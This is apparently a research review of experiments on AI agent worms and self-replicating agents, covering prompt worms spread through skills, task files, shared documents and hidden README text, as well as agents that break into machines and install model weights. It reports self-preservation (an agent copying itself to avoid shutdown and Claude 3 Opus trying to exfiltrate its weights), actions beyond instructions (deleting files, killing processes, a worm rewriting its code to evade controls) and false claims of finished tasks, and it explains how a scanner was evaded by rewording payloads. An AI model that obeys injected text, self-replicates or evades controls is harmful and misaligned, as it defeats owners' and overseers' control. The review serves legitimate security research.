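The current version adds a fifth model, for a total of 2,250 trials. The success rate is now 63% overall and 82% for the skill route. By subtraction, the worm's success rate against the fifth model was somewhere between 54% and 60%. The researchers left out Anthropic's Claude models because of regional restrictions and usage policies, so the results don't cover one of the model families that OpenClaw users most often choose.

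The first version lists pre-installed skill packages among the parts of the test that the researchers scripted. The high rate for skills therefore seems to measure how often agents obey a skill's set-up instructions, more than how often they would install a skill because another agent recommended it.

*AgentWorm* also describes the infection as starting from a single message, but the infected agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns, and could start again twice if it failed. On the first attempt, success ranged from 22% with Kimi-K2.5 to 62% with MiniMax-M2.5. Retrying helped most against inconsistent models. When the first attempt failed, more than half of trials still ended in infection with MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 23% for Kimi-K2.5 and 15% for GLM-5.

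In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the worm's success varied with its payload, although they conclude that the payload made no difference. Across the four models, the worm succeeded 71% of the time when it collected details about the computer and 59% when it fetched remote instructions. With GLM-5 and the direct route, the rates were 62% and 16%, so some models evidently check what they are about to install.

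### After the infection

In a separate test, the worm was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts in all 90 infections. The payload ran again on 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

An agent can also spread the worm without running its payload. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the worm into its file in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the payload in only 48%, because it often refused the suspicious command when the session started. The researchers compare such agents to people who carry a disease without symptoms. An owner who watches only for harmful commands would miss these agents.

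To test longer chains, the researchers let the worm travel up to five hops, each to a clean agent. They ran 30 chains for each route, apparently on MiniMax-M2.5, their default model and the easiest to infect.

| Route | Average length of chain | Success at each hop |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

The direct route, the only one that uses a self-replicating prompt in the full sense, did worst because a model had to write out the text again at every hop. The wording drifted, and an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. With the other two routes, the agents passed on only a link or the name of a skill. The worm's text stayed in one place, which protected it from drift, but whoever hosts the page or runs the marketplace could end the outbreak by deleting the text.

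Zhang and colleagues then tried the worm on Hermes Agent, a framework that Nous Research developed independently. Hermes loads only a short description of each skill at the start and scans new skills for dangerous commands. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time, so the researchers reworded them, and the scanner no longer flagged them. The adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

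They did not test the web route on Hermes, because Hermes blocks addresses on private networks and the test page was on one. That restriction would not block an attacker's page on the public internet. The result supports their view that the weakness comes from a shared design, though it covers only one other framework, one model and one route.

### Infection through an agent's task list

For a paper published in May 2026, Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches an agent framework's source code for every file that the agent can write and the model will later read. It found 31 such files in three open-source frameworks, which Zha and Wang don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. The frameworks load five of the files into the system prompt and the other 26 into the user prompt, the part of the input that normally holds the current request.

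Their worm uses files of the second sort (passages that a framework presents to the model as work to do now). Many agents have a heartbeat, a scheduled check of a file of pending tasks, which lets them send a reminder or finish a job without a new message from the owner. The attack takes these steps:

1. The attacker posts a message in a channel that the agent reads.
2. The agent saves the message, or its own version of it, in the task file.
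3. At the next scheduled check, the framework puts the file into the model's input.
4. The model follows the instructions and posts the worm in a shared channel.
5. Another agent reads the post and saves it in its own task file.

An infected agent can pass the worm on without anyone messaging it, so how fast the worm spreads depends mostly on how often the agent checks its tasks. Zha and Wang say an outbreak could reach every connected agent within minutes if checks are frequent, but they did not measure this.

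They found that models obeyed malicious text in the user prompt more often than the same kind of text in the system prompt. They suggest that training teaches models to treat the user's words as direct orders and the system prompt as background, and that models give more weight to text near the end of their input, where the user prompt comes. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper gives the compliance rates only as "High" and "Lower", so the size of the effect is unknown. AgentWorm also worked well when placed in AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads into the system prompt, so an attacker who can reach only the system prompt still has a good chance of succeeding.

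The worm travelled three hops within each framework. It also crossed unchanged from one framework to another, in a three-hop chain through a shared channel. This works because the worm is written in ordinary language, and each agent finds its own file to save it in. In another test, an agent that could only edit files and send messages passed the worm to an agent that could run commands, which then ran them. The worm thus combined the two agents' permissions, as in Prompt Infection.

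Some of the evidence is limited. Zha and Wang tested only two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small and old by late 2026. They report 100% compliance for each but don't say how many trials they ran.

### Reading and writing

In conventional computer security, the main risk of letting a program write to a file is that it may corrupt something, and the main risk of letting it read a file is that it may leak a secret. Zha and Wang argue that for agents, reading can be the more dangerous of the two. Reading an attacker's text exposes the model to prompt injection, and the model controls all the agent's tools. They write the dangerous pattern as

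*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*

where *W*(*f*) is the writing of an attacker's text to a file *f*, *R*(*f*) is a later reading of *f* into the model's input, *A* is a harmful action, and ≺ means "comes before". The steps can be weeks apart. Each is something that the agent has permission to do, so a system that checks permissions one at a time sees nothing wrong.

The sequence explains the danger better than the slogan about reading, because a file does harm only if it is poisoned and a model reads it. In the paper's own permissions test, the worm could still spread when the agent was unable to write files, but it did not last. When the agent could write files but not send messages, the worm lasted but did not spread. In older systems, malware that adds itself to a computer's list of start-up programs also does nothing until the computer reads the list. Prompt injection is new in that it lets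 almost any file serve as a start-up list.

### Keeping the text intact

Agents summarise and paraphrase text before saving it or sending it on, which makes it harder for a prompt to spread far. AgentWorm's direct route deals with this by checking each copy. Zha and Wang looked for text that keeps its effect when reworded. They had one model propose texts, another summarise them as an agent would, and a third judge whether the instructions to persist and spread remained. The resulting texts kept more of their meaning than unoptimised ones, although heavy summarising still destroyed the exact wording.

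In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos and colleagues used simulated evolution to produce texts that spread among teams of coding agents and along simple chains of agents. The surviving texts contained instructions to pass them on word for word. Some were also presented as protection against memory loss, with instructions to save them in SOUL.md so that they would outlast the conversation. One promoted a cryptocurrency, and another made agents run a command.

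### Worms that travel in shared files

A self-replicating prompt can also spread between agents that never exchange a message, if their users share files. The AI security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this with coding assistants, in an attack that *Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025) calls CopyPasta. The attack's instructions are in a README, the file that introduces a software project, inside a comment that is hidden when the file is displayed normally. They are disguised as a software licence that every file in the project must include. Coding assistants treat licences as important because leaving one out can cause legal trouble.

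HiddenLayer put the text into a sample project and asked Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in assistant, to create a new project from it. Cursor added a harmless line of code that contacted the company's website and wrote a new README containing the hidden instructions. If the developer published that project, the next person to build on it with a coding assistant could repeat the process. Yeung reports that three other assistants, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the text into new files, but gives no success rates.

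Yeung describes CopyPasta's spread as semi-autonomous, which seems right because a developer has to start from an infected project, accept the assistant's changes and share the result. Yeung criticises Morris II because people usually check emails before sending them, but a developer who reviews the changes can stop CopyPasta in the same way. CopyPasta does have two advantages over Morris II. Developers may look less closely at a licence notice than at an email to a colleague, and people go on to run the code.

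*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads through shared files and lasting memory. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report that contains the attack. The assistant saves the attack's instructions in its memory. When she asks it days later to write a handover note for Bob, it includes the attack. Bob's assistant reads the note, and the cycle repeats. The two assistants have no channel between them and act only when their owners ask.

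The researchers tested this on OpenClaw with invented users, documents and tasks, in settings such as customer support and party planning. An AI agent, with some human guidance, improved the attack's wording separately for each target model. The researchers then kept the wording unchanged and tested it with new goals and tasks. In the larger simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the agents and travelled up to eight hops. These are among the few results for a self-replicating prompt on a model from the second half of 2026, and they suggest that newer models are still vulnerable.

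The main version of the attack, however, relies on an outside web service. When an assistant had to remember the whole text and write it out again, parts went missing at every hop. The researchers therefore told the assistants to send each new document to the service, which inserted a clean copy of the text. The assistant then had to remember only the goal and a short instruction to use the service. OpenClaw allows this by default because it can contact any public web address. The researchers argue that the agent still does the replicating, because it writes a short form of the attack into the document before it calls the service. That is a fair point, but defenders have a single service to block or shut down.

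### Live systems, private copies and claims to be first

None of these experiments infected an agent that belonged to a stranger. They differ in how much of the real environment they kept:

| Source | Software | Where it ran | Furthest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung | Cursor and three other coding assistants, as their makers supply them | HiddenLayer's own sample project | One copy, into a new project |
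| *AgentWorm* | Unmodified OpenClaw, version 2026.3.12 | Private instances on one computer, with simulated chat channels | Five hops, the limit of the test |
| *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* | Three unnamed open-source frameworks | The researchers' own agents and accounts, connected to Slack and Telegram | Three hops, including across frameworks |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | OpenClaw | Simulated workplaces and households | Eight hops |

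Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real chat would slow their worm. Other messages would compete for the model's attention, and a person might notice one agent telling another to change its configuration. Some owners would also have changed the default settings, and OpenClaw's optional sandbox stopped the worm completely.

*AgentWorm* claims to be the first self-replicating worm against a production-scale agent framework. It also wrongly describes earlier attacks as limited to a single hop, when Morris II had already copied itself along a chain of 20 assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that this result is missing from the first edition of the Morris II paper, but the second edition came out more than a year before AgentWorm. The claim about production software is better supported, because Morris II ran on assistants that its researchers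 had built, and Yeung used real products but showed only one copy and no chain.

Zha and Wang claim that theirs is the first worm to cross production frameworks with no human action after the first message, and they cite AgentWorm as concurrent work. AgentWorm also spread without human help once a trial had begun, although the researchers sent each infected agent a routine message to see whether it would pass the worm on. The heartbeat makes that message unnecessary. Zha and Wang also say that existing attacks do not account for the damage done by paraphrasing, but they overlook AgentWorm's word-by-word check.

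Their worm's spread from one framework to another does seem to be new. Zhang and colleagues adapted their own worm for Hermes Agent but did not show it spreading there from OpenClaw. However, other researchers can't easily confirm the spread between frameworks while the frameworks' names and the text of the worm that crossed between them remain secret.

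## Agents that install a copy of a model on another machine

The worms described so far consist of text, and the models that read them stay where they are. For an agent built on an open-weight model, copying itself to a new machine takes five steps:

1. Obtain a machine. The agent can rent one, which requires an account and money, or break into one.
2. Get the weights onto it, either from the old machine or from a public library of models. An API-based replicator needs only working credentials.
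3. Set up the inference server. The agent installs the software, fits it to the machine's graphics processors and loads the weights.
4. Start the copy. The agent installs the harness, connects it to the new inference server and passes on its instructions.
5. Keep the copy running through restarts, unpaid bills and attempts to remove it.

An agent has to complete the steps in order, so its chance of completing several is the product of its chances at each one. If it succeeds at each of the first four steps 80% of the time, it produces a running copy only about 41% of the time. Good results on separate steps can therefore make an agent look closer to replicating than it is.

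In almost all the experiments below, researchers told the agent to replicate, so the results show whether it could. In a few cases an agent copied itself without a direct order, and those cases are harder to interpret.

### Early tests of the separate steps

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, now called METR, coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" and tested agents on related tasks. These included starting a server on Amazon's cloud, transferring the weights of GPT-J (a small open-weight model) and getting an agent to run on it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier evaluations and shows that these tasks covered most of the first four steps.

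The agents could use a command line, write code and recover from some mistakes. But they repeated themselves, invented facts, made unrealistic plans and misdiagnosed errors, according to findings quoted in Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*. In similar tests by Google DeepMind in 2024, neither of the two Gemini models tested completed a single task. When OpenAI tested o3-mini in early 2025, its staff reviewed the runs that had passed and found that the model had silently left out major parts of each task.

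The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much larger set of tests in April 2025. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, worked backwards from a replicating agent to the abilities it would need, and divided those until each was small enough to test. They ended up with 20 families of tasks, containing 86 tasks in all, and tried them on five leading models. The announcement of AISI's *RepliBench* gives some examples:

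- The agent opens an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message checks.
- It copies a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength.
- It produces a selfie and a matching fake identity card to get through a simple identity check.
- It installs a copy of itself on a network of machines, and the testers check whether the copy can do the same.

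The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. These are "pass@10" scores, which count a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would score about 50%. An agent replicating in the real world might be able to retry some steps, but a failed break-in or a rejected identity card can alert someone.

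The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable server or sending cryptocurrency. They could also copy out weights that had only simple protection. They did worse when the protection was realistic, and when they had to set up a copy that would keep running. All of them failed the identity check, often because they tried to draw an ID card from simple shapes. AISI expected this to change quickly, since better image generators came out soon after the tests.

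Models may have been capable of some tasks they failed. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious.

AISI argues that a model that can't do every one of these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but that one that can do them all might still fail at the whole sequence. The first claim depends on how the agent gets access to a machine. An agent that breaks into a server doesn't need to open an account or pass an identity check, so failing at those tasks wouldn't stop it.

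Air and colleagues cite a later rise from 5% to 60%, which the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Surviving on the open internet is still harder than succeeding on an evaluation.

### Complete copies at Fudan University

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked agents to carry out the whole sequence. Their first study, from December 2024, used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* discusses this experiment.

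In March 2025, Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They chose mainly open-weight models so that the copies would not depend on a company's servers. Each agent ran in a container, a walled-off part of a larger server that behaves much like a separate machine. The researchers instructed each agent to replicate itself in a second container and gave it the passkey for requesting one.

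The agent then had to transfer its weights and harness, install the software they needed, and start both. The researchers gave it no procedure and deliberately left some packages off the list of required software, so it had to work out what was missing. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A trial counted as a success if the new model and the new agent were both running and the new agent answered a greeting.

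Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The agents using Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of trials, and the one using Qwen2.5-14B in 30%. More than 11 systems may be capable, since an agent with a 10% chance of success per trial would fail all ten about a third of the time.

Pan and colleagues ran their tests on a server with eight high-end graphics processors, and the target container had one of these to itself. They emphasise that a model with 14 billion parameters can run on a personal computer, but their results don't show an agent copying itself between two home computers.

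In the logs, one agent using Qwen2.5-72B started with a plan of three vague steps and filled in the details as it explored its own files, finishing after 32 rounds of its loop. Another didn't know how to start the inference server. It guessed a location for the program, read the script there, realised it was the wrong one and searched the disk until it found the right one. This is ordinary system administration. Success rates rose with the models' general ability, with a correlation of 0.69 between success and the score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models.

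### Why weaker models succeeded where stronger ones had failed

The models tested at Fudan were weaker than those OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested, yet they did better. Pan and colleagues attribute this to their harness, which makes the model write down its understanding of the situation, what is still missing, what it has learned and a plan for the next three steps before each command. They say earlier evaluations failed to bring out what the models could do.

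They describe this harness as generic and not designed specifically for dangerous abilities, while the university's project page calls it "optimized" to draw out as much ability as possible. Both may be true, because a harness that improves planning helps with any long task.

The test was also easier in some ways. The agent received the passkey for the new machine, and its project folder already contained scripts for starting the model. OpenAI's tasks involved a Bitcoin wallet, and DeepMind's used Google's cloud. However, the Fudan agents had to copy the whole system, while OpenAI's tasks required installing a small model but no agent.

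Pan and colleagues say they couldn't identify the cause of the difference, because the companies had published too little about their harnesses and tasks. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* accepts that the Fudan team succeeded where OpenAI had failed, and recommends controlled experiments that vary the model and the harness, which would settle most of the dispute.

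Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab's *Science of Frontier AI Risk Evaluation and Discovery*, which counts the first Fudan study as the lab's own work, now advises researchers who report that "a model can self-replicate" to specify the model, harness, environment, task, budget and success rate. It also warns that a success may overstate the risk if the task is too artificial. This is good advice, and it applies to the Fudan group's own announcement that AI had crossed a red line.

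### Copying without a direct order

Pan and colleagues tried three more scenarios, all with Qwen2.5-72B. In the first, the agent read a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut down its current version. Its instructions were to analyse the notice and try to keep the system and its processes running during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another machine.

The researchers present this as self-replication without explicit instruction. No one explicitly told the agent to copy itself, but it had orders to keep the system running, and the reason given in the notice for the upgrade was the risk of self-replication. Copying was an obvious way to do what the user had asked. The researchers describe only one run, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

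In the second scenario, the agent was told to replicate, but the new machine lacked some software, had its network ports in use or had too little disk space. The agent installed the missing software, stopped other programs and deleted existing files to make room. The instruction didn't mention this, and a person who wanted a copy of an agent would probably not have wanted it.

In the third scenario, the researchers told the agent to prevent anyone from killing its process, and it set up a background program that restarted the process whenever it stopped. The 11 models that copied themselves did so in the main test, under a direct order to replicate. Some press accounts merge the two and wrongly report that these models copied themselves when told to avoid being killed.

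Pan has since run experiments in which agents, with only a little prompting, broke into remote computers and copied themselves there to gain resources. How much the agents chose to do this themselves depends on the exact wording of the prompts. Pan has said his experiments don't prove that uncontrolled spread is about to happen.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa lab, tests whether agents can break into other machines, but not whether they leave copies of themselves there. It reports that leading systems can exploit real flaws in websites, move through networks built to resemble a company's, and alter their attack programs to get past the target's defences.

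### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published an experiment that joined the break-in to the copying. The agent started on one machine and had to take over a second, which ran a website with a planted weakness. Across more than 1,000 runs, they used four kinds:

- The site had a faulty check on a hashed value (a short code computed from data such as a password), and an attacker could get around it.
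- The site treated a visitor's text as part of the template from which it built its pages, and so ran it as code.
- The site was open to SQL injection.
- The site trusted a visitor's own statement of who they were, so anyone could pose as the administrator.

The prompt told the agent to break in, find the login details for the machine and install a copy of the model and its harness there, but it didn't name the flaw to use. In a typical successful run, the agent examined the site, found the flaw and used it to reach an administrator's page or a database that held the machine's username and password. It logged in, took full control and checked the graphics processors and disk space. Then the agent, or the helper it had started, transferred the weights, installed an inference server and sent the copy a test question.

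| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs refused | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 56% | 33% | 15% |
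| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 19% | 33% | 27% |

These figures are for the first target. Qwen3.5-122B did worse on later targets, so the paper gives its success rate as 6% to 19%.

Claude Opus 4 produced a working copy in 6% of its runs, and about nine months later Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 81%. The improvement was all in moving the large weights file and setting up an inference server, since Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It copied the weights in only eight of them and got a working model in two. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and copied the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but the copies usually failed to answer. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy.

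The Qwen agents had trouble at both stages. Qwen3.5-122B took full control in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but it started the helper that was supposed to do the copying in only half of those. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after that point to transfers that timed out or helpers that ran out of context window, "rather than capability limits". Running out of context is still a limit, but a better harness may remove it without any change to the model.

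Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded 33% of the time, but they did different tasks, which weakens Air and colleagues' claim that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had to install Qwen3.5-122B, a 119 GB model that needs two graphics processors, and did the whole job in one session. Qwen3.6-27B installed a copy of itself, which is a smaller file and needed only one processor, and it had a helper. One rate comes from 12 successes in 36 runs and the other from 16 in 48, so either could also be off by more than ten percentage points.

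### The chain of copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether the new agents could repeat the process. They first did this in containers, by saving the state of a machine that an agent had taken over and starting the next run from there against a new target with a different weakness. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

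Each later hop started from a saved successful run of the previous hop. If Qwen3.5-122B had only one try at each machine, it would complete all three hops about once in a thousand attempts, though an attacker could retry. The falling success rates don't necessarily mean that copies get worse, because the three targets differed. On the second target, the agent took control in 94% of runs, more often than on the first, and most failures again happened during copying.

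In these runs, the researchers' own software started the agent for each new hop. They also tried having the helper start it, which worked in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B.

The second test used four ordinary virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, rented from three providers. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt and then left it alone. It broke into the American machine, copied its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the new agent. That agent did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next one to the Indian machine. Each hop exploited a different weakness, and all three took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

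The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* quotes Palisade's claim that its work was the first documented case of AI self-replication through hacking. The article also mentions a public simulator the group built to show a worst case. The claim seems reasonable for an agent that moves its own weights, since the Fudan agents of 2025 were given access to the new machine.

The researchers set the route of the international chain in advance. The prompt named the target, and they had edited the address list on each machine so that the same name led to the next machine in line. The agents worked out how to get into each machine but did not choose which one to enter. The distance between machines added little difficulty, because logging in to a server in India is much the same task as logging in to one next door. The test does show that the results did not depend on containers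 or saved states.

### What Claude and GPT copied

Claude and GPT installed Qwen's weights and a harness for Qwen, not their own weights or the custom harness in which the researchers ran them. The 81% is therefore not a rate of self-replication. The highest self-replication rate in the experiment was 33%, for Qwen3.6-27B.

A Qwen agent that installs Qwen has a successor with the same abilities, but when Claude Opus 4.6 installs Qwen, the successor is a weaker model that manages to copy itself to the next machine perhaps one time in ten. A chain that starts with Claude would therefore slow down sharply after the first machine.

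To copy itself, Claude would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic's systems, and the models tested in RepliBench struggled to extract weights under realistic protection. It would then need much more powerful hardware than a rented server with one or two processors. Air and colleagues acknowledge both obstacles, but suggest that a capable system might get around them by training a smaller model to imitate itself or by using a different model. Qwen might be good enough for an agent whose only goal is to complete its task. It would be misleading to say that Claude had escaped in that case, but people would still have many unwanted agents to remove.

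### Objections to these experiments

Most of the criticisms concern how much the researchers supplied in advance. The three main studies compare as follows:

| Step | Black and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a machine | Separate tests of opening accounts, paying and passing identity checks | Request one, using a passkey in the instructions | Break into a named machine with one planted weakness |
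| Get the weights | Separate tests against protection of varying strength | Copy them from a local folder | Copy them from the starting machine or download them |
| Set up the inference server | Part of the replication tasks | Yes, with start-up scripts in the folder | Yes |
| Start the copy | Yes, and check whether it can replicate in turn | Yes | Only in the chain tests |
| Keep it running | Separate tests | One demonstration, on request | Not tested |

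Air and colleagues concede that their targets were easy. Each had a single weakness that was simple to exploit, and each stored the machine's login details where the website could read them. Real sites rarely do this, so an attacker would usually have to find another way to get from the website to the machine it runs on. Air and colleagues argue that other research already shows agents getting better at breaking in, and that their own contribution is to study what happens afterwards.

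That reply is fair but incomplete, because the overall success rate is the rate of taking control of the target multiplied by the rate of then installing a working copy. Of the 35 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 took control, 29 ended with a working copy. If it could take control of better-protected machines only 10% of the time, its overall success rate would fall from 81% to about 8%. The worm that Guan and colleagues published a month later is more informative here, because it devises an attack for each machine it encounters.

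Air and colleagues also concede that no one was defending the targets. The machines had no firewall for the website, no limit on repeated attempts and no software to detect intruders. *AgentCyberRange* provides some evidence that agents can get past defences on the machine itself. But none of the replication experiments included a human defender, who could disconnect a server after noticing 119 GB arriving on it.

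The need for suitable processors is probably the strongest objection for now. Watkins, an expert interviewed by Live Science, said that copying a full language model is unlike copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because of the resources it needs. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. His point about resources is convincing for the largest models, but less so for Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Air and colleagues add that the model is small enough for consumer hardware, though they tested it only on a data-centre processor.

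They also concede that their agents didn't have to search for a target. They note that they didn't train a model to replicate or tune the prompts and harness for any particular model, and that doing either might raise the rates. A serious attacker would do both. The easy targets could therefore make the published figures too high for the open internet, while the untuned agents could make them too low, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

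Finally, Air and colleagues state that every agent in the Palisade experiment was explicitly told to break in and replicate. The experiment therefore reveals little about what a model would do unprompted, as the refusals show. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first hop, none at the second and 78% at the third. The model was the same at each hop, so its refusals must depend heavily on details of the prompt and the target.

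Evidence about unprompted copying comes from other studies. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) adds a test in which agents face a persistent threat of termination. In both cases, the researchers gave the model a clearer reason to copy itself than models in ordinary use usually have.

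## Worms that run their own model on the machines they take over

In Palisade's chain across four countries, the researchers chose the targets and supplied the processors. A worm on a real network would have to find its own targets, work out a way into each one, and get computing power for its model. In June 2026, a team from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow released an adaptive worm into a simulated company network to test whether it could do this. In October, Anthropic tested how much of the same work small models could do on cheap household devices.

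Both teams instructed their agents to spread or to install a model, so the results measure capability. They don't show that a model would start a worm without being instructed to.

### How the adaptive worm gets into a machine

Guan and colleagues started each run with one copy of the worm on one machine. It knew nothing in advance about the other machines on the network, their operating systems or their weaknesses. Each copy worked through the same steps:

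1. It scans the network and picks a machine that no other copy is attacking.
2. It examines that machine to see which services are running and in which versions.
3. It guesses at a weakness and tries to exploit it, to gain the ability to run commands there.
4. If its access is limited, it looks for a way to gain an administrator's control.
5. It transfers its harness, installs the software that the harness needs and starts a new copy, which begins again at step 1.

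If an attempt fails, the harness adds the outcome to the model's input, and the model revises its approach. After several failures in a row, the harness makes the model try a different weakness, and eventually a different machine.

Suppose a worm reaches a server with a web form. A conventional worm with no exploit for that form can only move on. The adaptive worm can submit test input, notice a database error in the reply, infer that the form may be open to SQL injection and write an attack. If the attack fails because of a misplaced quotation mark, the model can use the next error message to correct it.

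The worm's model is an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. Guan and colleagues withhold the model's name and the worm's code. In earlier evaluations, researchers had mostly dismissed models of this size as too weak for the job. Such models repeat attacks that have already failed, lose passwords they found an hour earlier and try to gain administrator control of machines they haven't yet entered. Guan and colleagues argue that these models reason well enough but lack knowledge of hacking techniques, and that a harness can make up for this. Their harness divides each decision among several calls to the model. For example, one call proposes a plan and another checks it against what has already failed. The harness also looks up guidance that fits the current machine. The argument agrees with Pan and colleagues' explanation of why their agents copied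 themselves when stronger models had failed to do so in other tests.

The harness does some of the copying too. When the model had to write its own installation commands, it kept making syntax errors, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools for the routine parts and left it to handle exceptions, such as a missing permission. With these tools, 88% of the machines the worm controlled ended up running a copy. That figure is for the model and harness together, so it doesn't show that the model could have done the copying unaided.

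The worm sometimes rewrote parts of its own code to get past security controls on a machine. The researchers had not told it to do this, although it served the goal they had set. Because of these rewrites, they could no longer trust the worm's logs, so they probed each machine separately to check whether a copy was running.

### Stolen computing

A worm that depends on a language model needs a powerful processor for as long as it spreads, so Guan and colleagues designed theirs to use the processors of machines it infects. When a copy reaches a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installs the model there and answers queries from copies on weaker machines, such as office computers and cameras. If that machine is overloaded or goes offline, the weaker ones switch to another. Cleaning some of the machines therefore doesn't stop the copies on the rest, which can attack the cleaned machines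 again.

Attackers have usually had to choose between precision and scale. A skilled team can tailor an attack to one company, but its time is expensive, so it concentrates on valuable targets. A conventional worm can attack indiscriminately at almost no cost, but it works only on machines with the vulnerabilities its fixed exploits target. Guan and colleagues argue that an adaptive worm removes this trade-off, because it tailors every attack and runs its model on its victims' machines, so the victims pay for the processing. Even a machine with no valuable data would then be worth attacking, because the worm could use it to attack others.

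This is convincing about money, but the worm's computing time is still limited. Time that a stolen processor uses on a machine that is hard to break into is not available for easier ones, and the harness limits how many steps a copy may take in each stage of an attack.

The main experiment also did not run on stolen computing power. Five of the 33 machines in the simulated company counted as having graphics processors, but a shared pool of processors outside the network answered all the worm's queries, because the researchers had only 30 and wanted to run several copies of the network at once. In a separate test with real processors attached to the target machines, the worm installed the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

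Guan and colleagues concede that the shared pool may have made the worm faster than one that starts with a single processor. They say the pool doesn't inflate the overall spread, because a copy that fails to install the model can use one installed earlier. But each run lasted a fixed seven days, and a slower worm would presumably have reached fewer machines in that time. They have shown that the worm can spread and that it can install its model on a captured machine, but they haven't shown a week-long outbreak that runs only on captured processors.

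The supply of suitable machines outside the laboratory is uncertain. Air and colleagues expected it to be the main bottleneck, while Guan and colleagues used two classes of processor and point out that manufacturers have shipped millions of them. Both can be true, because many of these processors are inside company networks, where a worm can't reach them directly from the internet but might reach them from a machine it has already infected.

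### How far the worm spread

The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human help after the start. The 33 machines included Linux servers, Windows servers and simulated internet-connected devices, and each had at least one planted weakness of a kind common in real companies.

| What the worm did | Average number of machines per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
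| Correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Installed and started a copy | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues give the second share as 73.8%, which is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses identified. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations, counting the machines infected directly from the starting point as the first. Two runs reached a seventh generation.

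The worm was slower than conventional ones. It took about five days to reach half of a small network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine worked. If it took over each machine only once, 23 successes per run would have required roughly 50 attempts. It still spread widely because a failed attempt used only some processing time, and another copy could try the same machine again.

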